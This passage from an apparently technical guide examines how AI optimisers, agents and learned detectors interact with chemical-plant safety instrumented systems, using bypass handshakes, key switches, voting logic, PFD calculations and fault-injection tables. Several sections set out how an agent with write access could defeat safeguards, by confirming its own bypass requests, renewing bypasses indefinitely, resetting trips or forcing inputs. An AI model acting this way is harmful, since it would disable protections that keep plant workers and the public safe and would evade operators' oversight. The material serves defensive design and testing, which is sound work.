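2. The safety controller returns the request for confirmation, without acting on it.
3. The control system confirms the request, and only then does the safety controller set the bypass.

At worst, a corrupted bit produces an unconfirmed request, which can't complete this exchange. The yearly chance of an unwanted bypass is the yearly chance of a false request multiplied by the chance that a confirmation follows. Suppose, for illustration, that a false request occurs once in ten years and a stray confirmation matches it one time in a million. An unwanted bypass would then occur once in ten million years.

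This calculation holds only if the request and the confirmation fail independently. If an agent decides to set a bypass and can send both messages, the second probability is close to 1. Unwanted bypasses then occur about as often as the agent makes the wrong decision, so the three steps add almost no protection.

In many plants the agent wouldn't need to send the confirmation itself. Kenexis explains that when one vendor supplies the operator station, the control system and the SIS, the operator presses a single button and the software usually handles the exchange in the background. An agent that can press the same button, or call the function behind it, gets the confirmation automatically. On older or general-purpose equipment, engineers have to program the exchange themselves, and an agent with broad write access to the control system might be able to produce both messages. A window that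 asks "are you sure?" wouldn't stop an agent that can operate the screen, because it can click "yes".

The exchange still protects against simpler AI faults. If an optimiser writes a setpoint to the wrong address and overwrites the bypass bit, nothing confirms the request and the sensor stays in service. A tester should try both a stray write and a complete, well-formed exchange from the AI component's account, because a pass on the first is no evidence that the system would block the second.

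Kenexis concedes a similar limit for human mistakes. In some batch processes, the SIS must ensure that enough diluting liquid flows into a reactive mixture, and the required flow changes with the recipe. If somebody types the wrong flow, the three steps transmit the wrong number without error. Kenexis suggests keeping a second copy of the recipes in the SIS and comparing the two. This would also catch a wrong value from an AI component, as long as the component can't edit the second copy.

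### Switches, timers and a separate station

The exchange lacks a condition that the AI component can't fulfil, and a hardwired enable switch can supply one. The safety controller ignores every bypass request unless someone has turned the switch. Rockwell Automation's *Maintenance Override Programming* (2008) stresses that enabling bypasses permits them but doesn't necessarily turn any on. A bypass therefore requires both the switch and a request, and software can supply only the request.

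The weakness is that people leave the switch on. Kenexis reports finding switches that had been in the enable position since commissioning in 1985. A spring-loaded switch, which returns to "off" when released, is somewhat better, but operators can hold it down with a paperweight. The company's president used to carry a wire with clips at both ends to use in place of a key. An AI component can't do any of this, but once a person has, the switch no longer blocks the AI's bypass commands.

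An agent that helps to plan maintenance will make most of its bypass requests during maintenance, when the bypass enable switch is on. If the switch is on for two hours a week, a request at a random time would have about a 1.2% chance of getting through, but the agent's requests are likely to succeed much more often. If the switch enables bypasses for a whole process unit, the agent could disable the low-flow trip while a technician calibrates a temperature sensor. Limiting the number of simultaneous bypasses reduces this risk, and the trade site Instrumentation Tools describes a design that checks both the hardwired enable and the number of bypasses already active.

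Timers limit how long a mistake lasts. The following figures assume that the example's high-temperature function is failed while it is bypassed, that demands are equally likely at any time, and that nothing else provides protection.

| Total bypass time per year | Effective PFD | Band |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | SIL 2 |
| 8 hours | 0.0059 | SIL 2 |
| 72 hours | 0.013 | SIL 1 |
| 30 days | 0.087 | SIL 1 |

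After about 44 hours of bypass a year, this function falls below SIL 2. Kenexis says that no device should remain in bypass indefinitely and that the plant needs compensating measures while one is bypassed, such as an operator who watches an independent gauge and can close the valve by hand.

A note to clause 11.7.2.3 suggests considering time limits on bypasses, but Kenexis advises against shutting the plant down automatically when a limit of, say, 24 hours expires. An engineer who programs such a shutdown risks becoming "the most hated person by operations", and Kenexis thinks procedures may work better. An alarm that repeats until a supervisor renews or removes the bypass is a reasonable compromise. A person has to do the renewing, because an agent that can renew the bypass can keep the safety function disabled for months while each bypass stays within its limit.

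Perhaps the most useful barrier against an agent is a dedicated SIS station. Board operators can see the status of the SIS on their usual screens, but only this station can set a bypass, and it is in the shift supervisor's office and requires a password. Kenexis sees this arrangement becoming more common, mainly because it makes people follow the approval process and records who did what. It also separates the bypass command from all the software on the operators' stations, including any AI assistant. The separation is lost if the station permits remote access or if someone installs the assistant there.

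### Resets and restarts

Kenexis rates a reset as somewhat less risky than a bypass because, in a well-designed SIS, a reset command has no effect while the dangerous condition persists. It still suggests handling resets at the supervisor's station too, so that the supervisor learns about every trip.

An agent with reset rights could defeat that purpose. In the example reactor, a cooling fault might cause a trip at 210 °C, which stops the feed and lets the temperature fall to 205 °C. If an agent then resets the trip because the reading is back in range, the feed restarts with the cooling still broken, and the temperature climbs again. Each such reset leads to a new demand on the safety function before anyone has looked for the cause. A reset bit that stays at 1 could have the same effect if the safety controller responds to the bit's value. The controller should therefore respond only to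 a change from 0 to 1, and only after the dangerous condition has cleared.

Some plants can avoid sending a bypass command, for instance when they start a pump that has a low-flow trip. Operators traditionally bypass the trip, start the pump and then have to remember to remove the bypass. Kenexis recommends letting the SIS suspend the trip automatically. Once the flow has stayed above the limit for a set time, the SIS rearms the trip. If the flow doesn't arrive within perhaps 30 or 40 seconds, the SIS stops the pump.

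Operator stations then don't need a bypass button for this trip, so there is none for an AI component to press. But an AI agent could still suppress the trip temporarily by issuing start commands. If it kept restarting a blocked pump, the pump would run without flow for up to 40 seconds each time, so the SIS also needs to limit the number of starts per hour.

### The engineering station and the Triton attack

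An engineering station can change trip limits and force an input, which means holding it at a chosen value regardless of the real reading. A temperature input forced to 180 °C will never cause a trip in the example reactor. Barriers around the operator's bypass button don't prevent this, because changes made from the engineering station don't go through that button.

Under clause 11.7.3.1, the plant may have to disconnect this computer during normal operation. Kenexis finds that many owners ignore this. The safety manuals of some well-known SIL 2 controllers explicitly forbid leaving the computer connected while the process runs, while those of high-quality SIL 3 controllers often permit it. That permission concerns failures of the computer and its data link, and does not protect against a valid but harmful change from an agent with an engineer's account.

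Clause 11.7.3.3 prohibits using the engineering station to operate the plant, but people do it anyway. Kenexis once visited a small batch plant where the written procedure for moving to the next step was to force a contact in the controller's program. An agent asked to run the batches at such a plant would need to be able to force inputs, which would also let it suppress a trip.

Many controllers have a key switch that blocks program changes while it is in the "run" position. The switch is easy to use when the controller is a minute's walk away. Kenexis describes a gas field where controllers are up to an hour's drive apart and the gas contains 10 to 20% hydrogen sulfide, which is immediately dangerous at 100 parts per million. Sending someone to turn a key there may be riskier than leaving the controller open to remote changes, so owners in that position tend to rely on network barriers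 instead.

The 2017 Triton attack shows what can happen when an intruder can write to an SIS. Attackers broke into the network of a refinery in the Middle East, gained control of an engineering station, and used it to load malware into the memory of the safety controllers, whose key switches were in the "program" position. The US Department of Justice, which announced charges in 2022 against an employee of a Russian state research institute, said the attackers designed the malware to prevent the safety system from working while the plant appeared to run normally. Instead, the malware caused a fault, and the safety controllers shut the refinery down twice.

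The attack did not involve AI, but an AI assistant on an engineering station may have the same access by design: a network path to the controller, the right software and a valid account. The key switch is then the last barrier. The refinery was also lucky that the malware's fault led to a trip, because a correctly written change to a trip limit would have produced no fault. Testers can check the switch by attempting a harmless program change in the "run" position, and the plant can raise an alarm whenever someone turns the key.

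### Bypasses that people set on AI advice

A supervisor with a key and a password can still set a bypass because an AI adviser recommended it. Technical barriers don't prevent this, because the command comes from an authorised person. They also make the supervisor's judgement more important, since it may be the only check left.

People tend to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. In *5 AI Trends Defining the Future of Process Safety*, Shah (2026) recommends giving human reviewers a manageable workload and showing them the evidence behind an agent's flags. Both are sensible, but the evidence must come from a source other than the agent. If the adviser attributes a high temperature to a faulty sensor, the supervisor should see the other temperature readings directly from the SIS rather than the adviser's summary of them.

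Wrong advice is especially dangerous because an adviser that mistakes a real high temperature for a sensor fault recommends the bypass just before the trip is needed. The earlier table on bypass time does not account for this, because its figures are for demands that come at random. Suppose the adviser misreads one real temperature rise in ten, and supervisors accept half of the resulting recommendations. The function is then disabled in 5% of demands. Adding its own PFD of 0.005 brings the total to about 5.5%, which is in the SIL 1 band. With one demand every ten years, an unprotected event would occur about once in 180 years instead of once in 2,000.

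At the worst heating rate, the example reactor goes from 180 °C to 210 °C in 60 s, which is too fast for almost any approval process. A rise over several hours, however, leaves plenty of time to discuss the sensor, obtain approval and set the bypass. Most of this risk would be removed if nobody were allowed to bypass a sensor whose reading is moving towards the trip limit until an independent instrument had shown that the reading is false.

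Clause 11.7.3.2 forbids installing bypasses in a way that disables alarms or manual shutdown. If a technician bypasses a temperature sensor, a high reading from it should still sound an alarm. According to Kenexis, alarm management specialists object strongly to this because they regard an alarm from a bypassed device as a typical nuisance. An AI filter that learns from which alarms operators ignore may well hide such an alarm, even though it may be the only warning left during the bypass. The safest arrangement is to show SIS alarms and active bypasses on a display that the AI tool can't filter or rank.

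A plant can measure how far its staff rely on the adviser by inserting wrong bypass recommendations into simulator exercises and counting how many are accepted. If staff accept none of 29 independent recommendations, the plant can be 95% confident that the true acceptance rate is below 10%, since 0.9 to the power of 29 is just under 0.05. Showing a rate below 1% would take 299 recommendations with none accepted. People are also likely to be more alert in an exercise than on a real night shift, so the real rate may be higher. Because few plants could run enough exercises to show a rate much below 10%, a risk analysis should give little credit to human review of AI advice.

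## When the AI supplies an input to the trip decision

The barriers described so far keep AI outputs away from the safety controller. Some plant owners instead want to use an AI output in the trip decision, because a learned model may detect a danger that ordinary instruments miss. Engineers then have to show that the safety function still works when that output is wrong.

This section adds invented details to the example reactor. Three thermocouples, A, B and C, measure its temperature, and the safety controller closes the feed valve when at least two of them read above 210 °C. The owner adds a learned hot-spot detector, which examines infrared images of the reactor wall and outputs either "hot" or "normal".

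Engineers call the thermocouples' vote 2oo3, or two out of three. Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018) explains that the first number is how many devices must vote for a trip and the second is how many there are. A 1oo2 vote has a lower PFD, but 2oo3 causes fewer needless trips and is reliable enough with reasonable test intervals. Process Improvement Institute's *What Is Real RRF for 3 Sensors w Mid Value Select* (2021) attributes the popularity of 2oo3 in critical safety functions to this compromise.

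### A condition that ignores the AI's accuracy

Let f(x) be the decision of the original logic for thermocouple readings x, and g(x, a) the decision of the new logic when the AI component also outputs a. The AI input is safe to add if the following holds for every x and every a:

**If f(x) = trip, then g(x, a) = trip, and no later.**

Whenever the logic without the AI would trip, the logic with the AI also trips, whatever the AI outputs, even if it sends a frozen value, a malformed message or no message.

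Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK's nuclear regulator, describes this kind of argument. The system must be safe for every possible output of the AI component, so nobody needs to judge which outputs are correct. Adelard considers this feasible only where the outputs are simple or physically constrained. The hot-spot detector's outputs are simple enough because the voting logic receives only "hot", "normal" or no valid signal, even though the camera can produce more images than anyone could test. Combined with the eight possible patterns of thermocouple votes, these make 24 cases, which a test program can run in seconds.

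A truth table does not cover the words "and no later". Suppose the program waits up to 40 s for the detector's result before it counts the thermocouple votes. Every entry in the table would still be correct, but the trip could come too late, since the example has only 32.5 s to spare.

### Four ways to connect the detector

- **Parallel:** the reactor trips if two thermocouples are high *or* the detector outputs "hot".
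- **Veto:** it trips only if two thermocouples are high *and* the detector outputs "hot".
- **Replacement:** the detector takes over C's vote, so any two of A, B and the detector cause a trip.
- **Fault flag:** the AI component can declare one thermocouple faulty. The logic then ignores that thermocouple but still needs two votes.

In the table, "AI decides" means that some AI outputs lead to a trip and others don't.

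| Thermocouples above 210 °C | Without AI | Parallel | Veto | Replacement | Fault flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No trip | AI decides | No trip | No trip | No trip |
| A or B alone | No trip | AI decides | No trip | AI decides | No trip |
| C alone | No trip | AI decides | No trip | No trip | No trip |
| A and B | Trip | Trip | AI decides | Trip | AI decides |
| C and one other | Trip | Trip | AI decides | AI decides | AI decides |
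| All three | Trip | Trip | AI decides | Trip | Trip |

A design fails if "AI decides" appears anywhere in the last three rows, where the original logic would trip. Only the parallel design passes.

The drawback of the parallel design is needless trips. If the detector produces one output a second and one in a million is a false "hot", it shuts the reactor down about every 12 days. The logic could require "hot" to persist for 10 s, which would filter out brief errors and delay only the detector's own trips. The detector also needs a separate bypass. Otherwise, operators who are tired of false alarms can disable it only by bypassing the whole function, including the thermocouples.

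An owner can also lose the parallel design's advantage by relying on the detector. If the detector seems to work well, someone may propose raising the thermocouples' trip limit or testing them less often. The new logic would still pass a test against the weakened thermocouple vote, so the tester has to compare the new logic with the original vote.

The veto design would prevent many needless trips, but it also lets the AI component block any necessary one. If the detector misses one real overheating in ten, the function's PFD can't be lower than 0.1, however good the thermocouples are.

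In the replacement design, A and B together can still cause a trip, but if A is broken and reads low, B needs the detector's vote. In the original logic, B and C would have caused the trip. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* describes how a 2oo3 arrangement degrades to 1oo2 after a safe failure of one unit and to 2oo2 after a dangerous one. Similarly, a detector stuck at "hot" leaves 1oo2, and one stuck at "normal" leaves 2oo2. A missing signal must therefore count as "hot" in the replacement design, whereas in the parallel design the logic can ignore it and raise an alarm.

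### Repairing the fault flag

The fault flag fails because it can remove a correct vote. If A and B are both hot and the AI component flags A, only B's vote remains and the reactor doesn't trip.

Counting a flagged thermocouple as a vote *for* a trip fixes the problem. With A flagged, a high reading from either B or C is enough to trip the reactor. If any two of the three thermocouples are above the limit, at least one of them is B or C, so the reactor trips. More generally, an extra vote can never cancel a trip in logic that requires "at least two" votes, so an AI output that can only add votes always meets the condition.

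If the AI component flags a second thermocouple, the logic can trip at once or reject the flag, but it must not rely on the one remaining thermocouple. If A and B are actually hot and both are flagged, C may still read below the limit.

Fault flags are common in conventional voting. Siemens' *Wiring and Voting Architectures for failsafe Analog Input Modules* (2017) includes voting logic with and without evaluation of channel faults. In a two-device arrangement from the instrument maker Moore Industries, either device can normally cause a trip. A diagnosed fault in one device removes it from the vote, so the trip then depends on the other, and faults in both cause a trip. This is reasonable when the flag comes from the equipment's own diagnostics. If an AI component could set the flag, it could remove the only device that had detected the danger from the vote. Testers should therefore check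 what can set each fault flag and how setting it changes the vote.

The repaired design adds few needless trips. Suppose each thermocouple falsely reads high once in ten years and technicians resolve each flag within 72 hours. The chance that one of the two unflagged thermocouples causes a false trip in that time is about 2 × 72 / 87,600, or one in 600. At one flag a month, that is about one false trip every 50 years. If two flags cause a trip, a faulty or manipulated AI component could still shut the reactor down at any time, which is a good reason to reject the second flag.

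A simpler option is for the flag to raise an alarm without changing the vote. Process Improvement Institute describes this approach using a comparison with the median reading, without AI. A sensor that differs from the median by, for example, more than 5% for more than 5 minutes triggers an alarm, and technicians complete the repair within 72 hours. An owner who wants AI only to find drifting thermocouples should first check whether this comparison already finds them.

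### What a stuck detector does to the PFD

The truth table shows that the replacement design can fail, but not how much protection it loses. To estimate the loss, suppose each thermocouple has a dangerous failure rate λ of 0.000001 per hour, where a dangerous failure is a reading that stays low while the real temperature rises. Technicians find such failures only in a yearly test, so the test interval T is 8,760 hours and λT = 0.00876.

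A koon group fails when n − k + 1 of its parts have failed, according to Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using FTA*. For three thermocouples with a 2oo3 vote, that is two. The probability that a given pair has failed by time t is about (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3 over the year. There are three possible pairs, so:

PFD = 3 × (λT)²/3 = (λT)² = 0.000077

Squaring one thermocouple's average PFD (λT/2 = 0.00438) and multiplying by three gives 0.000058. This is too low because the probability of failure rises for all three thermocouples together and is highest just before the test.

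Now the detector replaces C and sticks at "normal". A and B must both vote for a trip, so one failure is enough to prevent it:

PFD = 2 × λT/2 = λT = 0.0088

This is about 114 times worse. The calculation assumes that the thermocouples fail independently, which is optimistic. A wrong calibration procedure or a layer of deposits can affect all of them, and Lundteigen and Rausand add a separate branch to the fault tree for such common causes. A simple way to model them is to assume that a fraction β of dangerous failures hits every thermocouple at once. With β = 5%, an assumption for this example, the results are:

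- **Three working thermocouples:** ((1 − β)λT)² + βλT/2 = 0.000069 + 0.000219 = 0.00029
- **Detector stuck at "normal":** (1 − β)λT + βλT/2 = 0.00832 + 0.00022 = 0.0085

| | Independent failures only | With 5% shared causes |
|---|---|---|
| Three working thermocouples | 0.000077 | 0.00029 |
| Detector stuck at "normal" | 0.0088 | 0.0085 |
| Ratio | 114 | 30 |

The ratio falls because the healthy vote is worse than in the first calculation, not because the stuck detector does less harm. If the 0.00029 is part of the function's earlier PFD of 0.005, the stuck detector raises the total to about 0.013. The function then drops from SIL 2 to SIL 1. With one demand every ten years, an unprotected event occurs about once in 750 years instead of once in 2,000.

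A detector that works most of the time can also be worse than the thermocouple it replaces. If failures are independent, the two are equally good when the detector misses about 0.6% of real overheating events. Demonstrating a miss rate that low would take hundreds of independent events, and a reactor that overheats once in ten years will have far too few.

A low miss rate isn't enough if the detector depends on one of the other voters. Suppose its developers trained it with thermocouple A's readings as an additional input, and it learned to follow them closely. It would score very well in tests with healthy sensors. But when A fails low, the detector also outputs "normal", and B can't cause a trip alone. The PFD is then at least A's own 0.0044, or 57 times the figure for three independent thermocouples. The tester can check for this by holding A's reading at 180 °C while showing the detector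 images of a hot wall.

### The architectures in TR 5469

The Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469 describes several ways to contain the errors of an AI component. Designers can use one or combine them:

- A **supervisor** looks for abnormal inputs, outputs or internal states.
- **Limiting logic** lets through only those outputs that a non-AI function has calculated to be safe.
- A **backup system** without AI takes over when the supervisor detects a problem. It can be another controller or simply a power cut.
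- **Voting** combines the outputs of several models.

Myklebust and colleagues combine these in a safety function. The trained model's output passes through the voting and limiting logic to a switch, which the supervisor can turn to the backup system.

This arrangement can block a valid trip. Suppose the hot-spot detector normally makes the decision and the thermocouples are the backup. If the detector wrongly outputs "normal" and the supervisor detects nothing unusual, the switch stays on the detector. Two hot thermocouples then have no effect, although they would have caused a trip under the original logic. The solution is to keep the backup connected at all times, as in the parallel design, so that its trip always gets through.

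It is hard to know how often the supervisor would miss such an error. TR 5469 warns that classifiers often fail silently, with wrong but confident outputs. Adelard advises against treating a model's confidence value as a probability, and against relying heavily on monitors to recognise inputs unlike the training data. It also points out that a non-AI monitor is unlikely to compute the correct output in every case, because if it did, the plant would use the monitor instead of the AI.

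Limiting logic meets the condition if it permits only a "trip" output once two thermocouples read above 210 °C. TR 5469 warns that simple limits can restrict an AI component so much that its output just matches the limiter's, which leaves no reason to have it. This problem matters more for an optimiser than for a trip, because the detector can still cause a trip when the limits don't require one.

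Limits need more care where a process keeps moving after a command. TR 5469 suggests barrier functions, which define a region that the process will not leave even under some worst-case control input. Its boundary, like a trip limit, has to allow for the time the backup takes to act.

Voting among models helps only if they make different mistakes. If three detectors each miss 10% of hot spots independently, a 2oo3 vote misses 2.8%, but it misses 10% if they all miss the same ones. TR 5469 therefore recommends diversity, such as different development teams, training data, labelling rules and sensors.

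Its classification scheme fits the parallel design less well. The parallel detector seems to belong in level C, which includes AI that clearly provides additional risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to the acceptable level of risk. But an assessor might choose level A1 because the detector can trip the reactor automatically. The scheme has no accepted route for a class III model at either level. It also doesn't distinguish an AI component that can only add trips from one that can prevent them, although non-interference depends on that difference.

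Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, questions how widely TR 5469 applies. The report describes AI as a model that holds knowledge and an algorithm that uses it, for instance to make a prediction. Ladkin compares this with a NASA experiment in which a neural network adjusted an aircraft's flight controls. The network output commands to the actuators, and no algorithm queried a model. The hot-spot detector fits the TR 5469 description, but a network that continuously adjusted a cooling valve would not. Ladkin also notes that courts may treat even an informative document as a guide to what the profession considers good practice. An owner who departs from these architectures would be wise to record the reasons.

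### Monitoring and updating the model

Myklebust and colleagues also present an extension, developed at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), that covers the period after installation. During this period, changes such as a new camera with a different resolution may make the model less accurate.

The extension separates monitoring from supervision. A monitoring component looks for outliers and gradual changes, measures performance and calculates an index of the model's degradation. A human supervisor uses this information to decide what to do. Another component can retrain the model offline and supply a retested replacement.

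A human supervisor makes sense for decisions about retraining, which can take days. In the example reactor, nobody could reliably diagnose a faulty detector and switch to a backup within the 32.5 s to spare, so immediate protection still has to be automatic.

The choice of design also has its greatest practical effect when the model is updated. Adelard warns that retraining changes a model's behaviour unpredictably and should be expected to introduce new errors as well as remove old ones. In the parallel design, the truth table remains valid after every update because no version of the model can prevent a thermocouple trip, whereas in the replacement design each update changes the reliability of the safety function.

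### When only the AI can detect the danger

Some safety functions have no conventional sensor, such as a thermocouple, to fall back on. For example, a camera system may use an AI model to stop a robot when a person comes near. If the model misses the person, the safety function is suppressed and the robot keeps moving. Separating the AI from the safety system can't help here, because there is no trip decision independent of the model to protect.

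The trip condition also can't show whether the detector is adequate. If nothing else would stop the robot, f(x) never equals "trip" and any detector passes, even one that is switched off. If the camera replaces a light barrier, the design fails if the camera can miss anyone the barrier would have detected. In both cases, the owner has to show that the detector is reliable enough.

*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of an AI person detector for a robot arm. The detector missed 1,897 of the 7,532 persons marked in 2,520 camera frames, or about 25%. The test set deliberately included difficult cases, such as people hidden behind boxes or fully covered by clothing, so the miss rate in ordinary use may well be lower.

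Their target was fewer than 0.00001 dangerous failures per hour. They calculated that nine consecutive frames would be enough, since 0.2518⁹ is about 0.000004. They note that this holds only if the misses are statistically independent. A person who bends down to tie a shoe looks much the same in every frame. If the detector misses 1% of people in all nine frames because of their posture, the true probability of nine consecutive misses is at least 0.01, about 2,500 times the calculated value.

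The calculation also compares a probability per group of frames with a rate per hour. This comparison is valid only if people approach the robot about twice an hour or less. With ten approaches an hour, there would be about 0.00004 dangerous failures per hour, four times the target, even if misses were independent.

Waiting for more frames also takes time. Assuming ten frames a second, nine frames take 0.9 s. Kurzidem and colleagues assume that arms and legs move at up to 2 m per second, so a hand could travel 1.8 m before the last frame arrives.

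They add conventional motion detection as a fallback for people whom the AI doesn't recognise. This parallel design should catch someone who is crouching but still moving, but it won't catch someone lying motionless. It also conflicts with the system's purpose, which is to let the robot continue when only an automated vehicle passes. If any movement stops the robot, every passing vehicle will stop it. If the AI can cancel the stop because it has recognised a vehicle, the AI has a veto, and a person mistaken for a vehicle is unprotected.

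### Whether AI belongs inside a safety function

Koelemij accepts that AI may optimise, advise and coordinate, but would keep it out of protection altogether. He wants protection layers to remain deterministic, independently validated and separate from adaptive or probabilistic decisions. Process safety, he argues, assumes that every controller, operator and sensor can eventually be wrong, so the last layer must not rely on the same kind of judgement as the layers it backs up. He also considers the case in which someone manipulates an AI component while it appears to work normally, which test results from an unmanipulated model do not protect against.

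This argument is very strong against the veto, the replacement and the original fault flag. It is weaker against the parallel design, which leaves the thermocouples and their vote exactly as Koelemij wants them. The remaining objections to that design are the risk of needless shutdowns and the added complexity in the safety controller.

Winther and Fredriksen (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, though they view AI more favourably. They argue that a system can use AI safely even if nobody can show that the AI itself is safe. Requiring the AI itself to be safe restricts which models engineers can use, and so reduces the benefit of using one. In their preferred arrangement, an independent safety function stays in place and a monitor selects, in each control cycle, whether the AI or the old control logic runs the process. A bad AI decision then causes at most an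 unnecessary trip, which is a reliability problem. The owner still has to show that neither the AI nor the monitor affects the safety function.

In the example reactor, such a monitor could return control to the old logic at 200 °C. At the worst heating rate, the temperature then takes 20 s to reach 210 °C. The sensor's 5 s delay leaves the old logic about 15 s to avoid a trip. If the old logic fails to do so, the SIS acts as before.

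Winther and Fredriksen also consider systems without an independent safety function. The owner then has to prove three claims:

1. The monitor detects that the system is leaving its defined bounds and hands over control before the state becomes unsafe.
2. The old control logic can avoid an unsafe state from that point.
3. Neither the AI nor the monitor can cause the old logic to fail.

They consider this viable in many situations, depending on how quickly the process can change. It would work far better for a large tank that takes hours to heat up than for a robot arm. The third claim is non-interference under another name, and they say the way to prove it is well known, though not trivial.

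Others accept AI inside a safety function under certain conditions. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the IET, a British engineering institution, acknowledges that AI development does not follow the methods in conventional safety standards. It proposes alternative safety arguments to close this gap, and recommends a precautionary approach where there is uncertainty and the consequences can be severe. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) points out that the tables in IEC 61508, which select software measures by SIL, do not cover AI, and that the standards have no metrics for how effective the measures are. A developer therefore can't simply follow the SIL 2 column. The paper proposes using assurance cases, which are structured arguments supported by evidence.

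The best reason to let AI supply an input to the trip decision is that some dangers are hard to detect in any other way. In NTNU's *Incorporating artificial intelligence (AI) in Safety-critical systems for CO2 capture*, learned models are expected to give early warning of drift towards hazardous states and to predict how an accident could escalate. The paper concludes that some of these features need to be part of the SIS. Adelard also includes a possible argument that an AI component's own hazards are acceptable because the component prevents or mitigates greater ones.

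Suppose that in the example reactor, a dangerous hot spot forms once in 50 years between the thermocouples, where none of them can detect it. A detector that catches nine out of ten such hot spots reduces unprotected events to one in 500 years. The detector is far too unreliable to replace a thermocouple, but in parallel with all three it prevents most of these accidents without weakening the protection they already provide.

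The disagreement is therefore mostly about functions that have no adequate conventional detector. Winther and Fredriksen suspect there are fewer of these than people assume. In their car example, radar or laser sensors with simple rules can prevent collisions, while AI makes the driving smoother. Where a conventional alternative exists, an owner has little reason to make a learned model safety-critical.

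Where none exists, an owner can limit the harm of a missed detection, for example by running the robot slowly enough that contact doesn't injure anyone. For the reactor, the owner could install the detector in parallel but leave it out of the PFD calculation. If the remaining risk from hidden hot spots is too high, adding thermocouples is a better-understood remedy than claiming that the detector catches 97.5% of those hot spots, the rate needed to meet a target of one event in 2,000 years.

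## Choosing and simulating the AI failures

An AI component may run for years before it fails dangerously, and the failure reveals a weakness in the trip only if it coincides with a demand. Testers therefore cause failures on purpose, a method called fault injection. IEC 61508 recommends this method (Farooqui and Sangchoolie, 2023, *Towards Formal Fault Injection for Safety Assessment of Automated Systems*).

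The simplest way to choose the failures is by what the control system receives from the AI component. A crashed program, a cut cable and a cloud outage all stop new messages from reaching the control system, so one test covers all three.

### Twelve failures at the AI's output

This section adds some invented details to the example reactor. The optimiser sends a time-stamped temperature setpoint once a minute, and a separate heartbeat signal to show that it is still running. The control system accepts setpoints from 170 to 190 °C and moves the working setpoint by at most 1 °C per minute. If it receives no valid setpoint for 2 minutes, it returns the working setpoint to 180 °C.

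In every row of the table, the SIS must act as if the AI component did not exist and close the feed valve within 17.5 s of the reactor passing 210 °C. The last column shows what the rest of the plant should do.

| Failure | Possible cause | How to inject it | Correct plant response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Crash, cut cable, cloud outage | Stop sending, first with the connection open, then with it closed | Raise an alarm and return to 180 °C |
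| Frozen value with a live heartbeat | The model hangs while another program sends the heartbeat | Repeat the last setpoint and time stamp, and keep the heartbeat going | As for silence |
| Late data | Overloaded computer or network | Delay messages by 1 s, 1 min and 10 min | Reject setpoints more than 2 min old |
| Out-of-range value | Model error, wrong unit | Send 190.1, 356, −1 and the largest number the format allows | Reject the value and raise an alarm |
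| Invalid data type | Software bug, changed format | Send text, an empty field and "not a number" | Reject the value and raise an alarm |
| Plausible but wrong "all normal" | The hot-spot detector misses a hot spot | Send "normal" while the thermocouples pass 210 °C | Trip on the thermocouples and show their readings |
| Slow drift | The process no longer matches the training data | Raise the setpoint by 0.1 °C per minute | Stop at 190 °C |
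| Oscillation | The model overcorrects | Alternate between 170 and 190 °C at several speeds | Limit the rate of change and raise an alarm |
| Flood of messages | A program retries without a pause | Send as fast as the connection permits | Discard the excess and keep the operators' screens current |
| Repeated bypass or reset requests | An agent is stuck in a loop | Send complete requests every second | Refuse and log them |
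| Writes to addresses the AI does not own | Outdated address list | Write a changed value to each address | Refuse and log them |
| Changed behaviour after an unannounced update | The supplier replaces the model | Change units, codes or response times during a run | Reject unknown formats and keep all limits in force |

Returning to a fixed setpoint follows advice from CISA and ASD's ACSC that every AI-enabled process should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. The agencies also advise owners to add the new AI failure states to their existing safety procedures.

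Loss of the AI output is common enough to plan for. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) cites 173 ChatGPT outages in 2023, or about one every two days. A plant that uses a remotely hosted model may therefore have to handle lost output repeatedly during normal operation.

A frozen value is harder to detect because a working system can also send the same value repeatedly. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026), a language model wrote setpoints to a simulated distillation column every five minutes. If the model used up its attempts to produce an acceptable setpoint, the software resent the last accepted one. The plant then received the same number as it would from a model that had hung. The time stamp should therefore come from the calculation that produces the setpoint, because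 one added by the communication software would keep updating while the model is stuck.

NaN ("not a number") is a value that computers produce for results such as zero divided by zero. In standard computer arithmetic, NaN is neither above nor below any number. A check that rejects setpoints above 190 °C or below 170 °C will therefore let NaN through, while a check that accepts only setpoints that are at least 170 °C and at most 190 °C will block it. The two checks treat every ordinary number identically, so only a test with NaN can distinguish them. If NaN reached the trip comparison, the condition "trip if above 210 °C" would never be true.

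Slow drift gets past the rate limit in the example, since 0.1 °C per minute is a tenth of what the control system allows. Only the range limit stops it, after 100 minutes. Oscillation can also get past the rate limit if it is slow enough. If the stand-in switches between 170 and 190 °C every minute, the working setpoint moves by only 1 °C each way, but if it switches every 20 minutes, the setpoint covers the full range.

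For a flood, the number of messages often matters more than the volume of data. A connection of 100 megabits per second can carry about 148,800 of the smallest Ethernet messages each second. A device that copes with a few large files may fail under that load, so the tester should try both.

Agents can also produce a steady stream of valid requests. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) discusses livelock, in which software keeps working without making progress, and the watchdogs that detect it. A heartbeat would not reveal livelock because the agent is still running. To detect an agent that keeps requesting the same reset, the plant needs to count the requests.

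An unannounced update can be a change to the supplier's settings as well as a new model. Rosenthal asked a hosting company to run a model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, but the host's template did not apply the request and the reasoning stayed on. Small changes can also have large effects. The model abandoned the product specification in 6 of 10 runs, and in none after Rosenthal changed one line of its instructions. An equally small unannounced change could introduce a failure like this one.

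Yu and colleagues reviewed 160 papers and code repositories and found discrepancies between the faults that injection tools simulate and the failures that occur in practice. A plant should therefore add to the twelve failures any others that appear in its own AI logs.

### Inputs, host computer or output

Testers can inject a fault at three places:

| Place | Example | What it can reveal | Main limitation |
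|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's inputs | Freeze the temperature reading that the optimiser receives | How the model reacts to bad data | A good model can hide a missing barrier |
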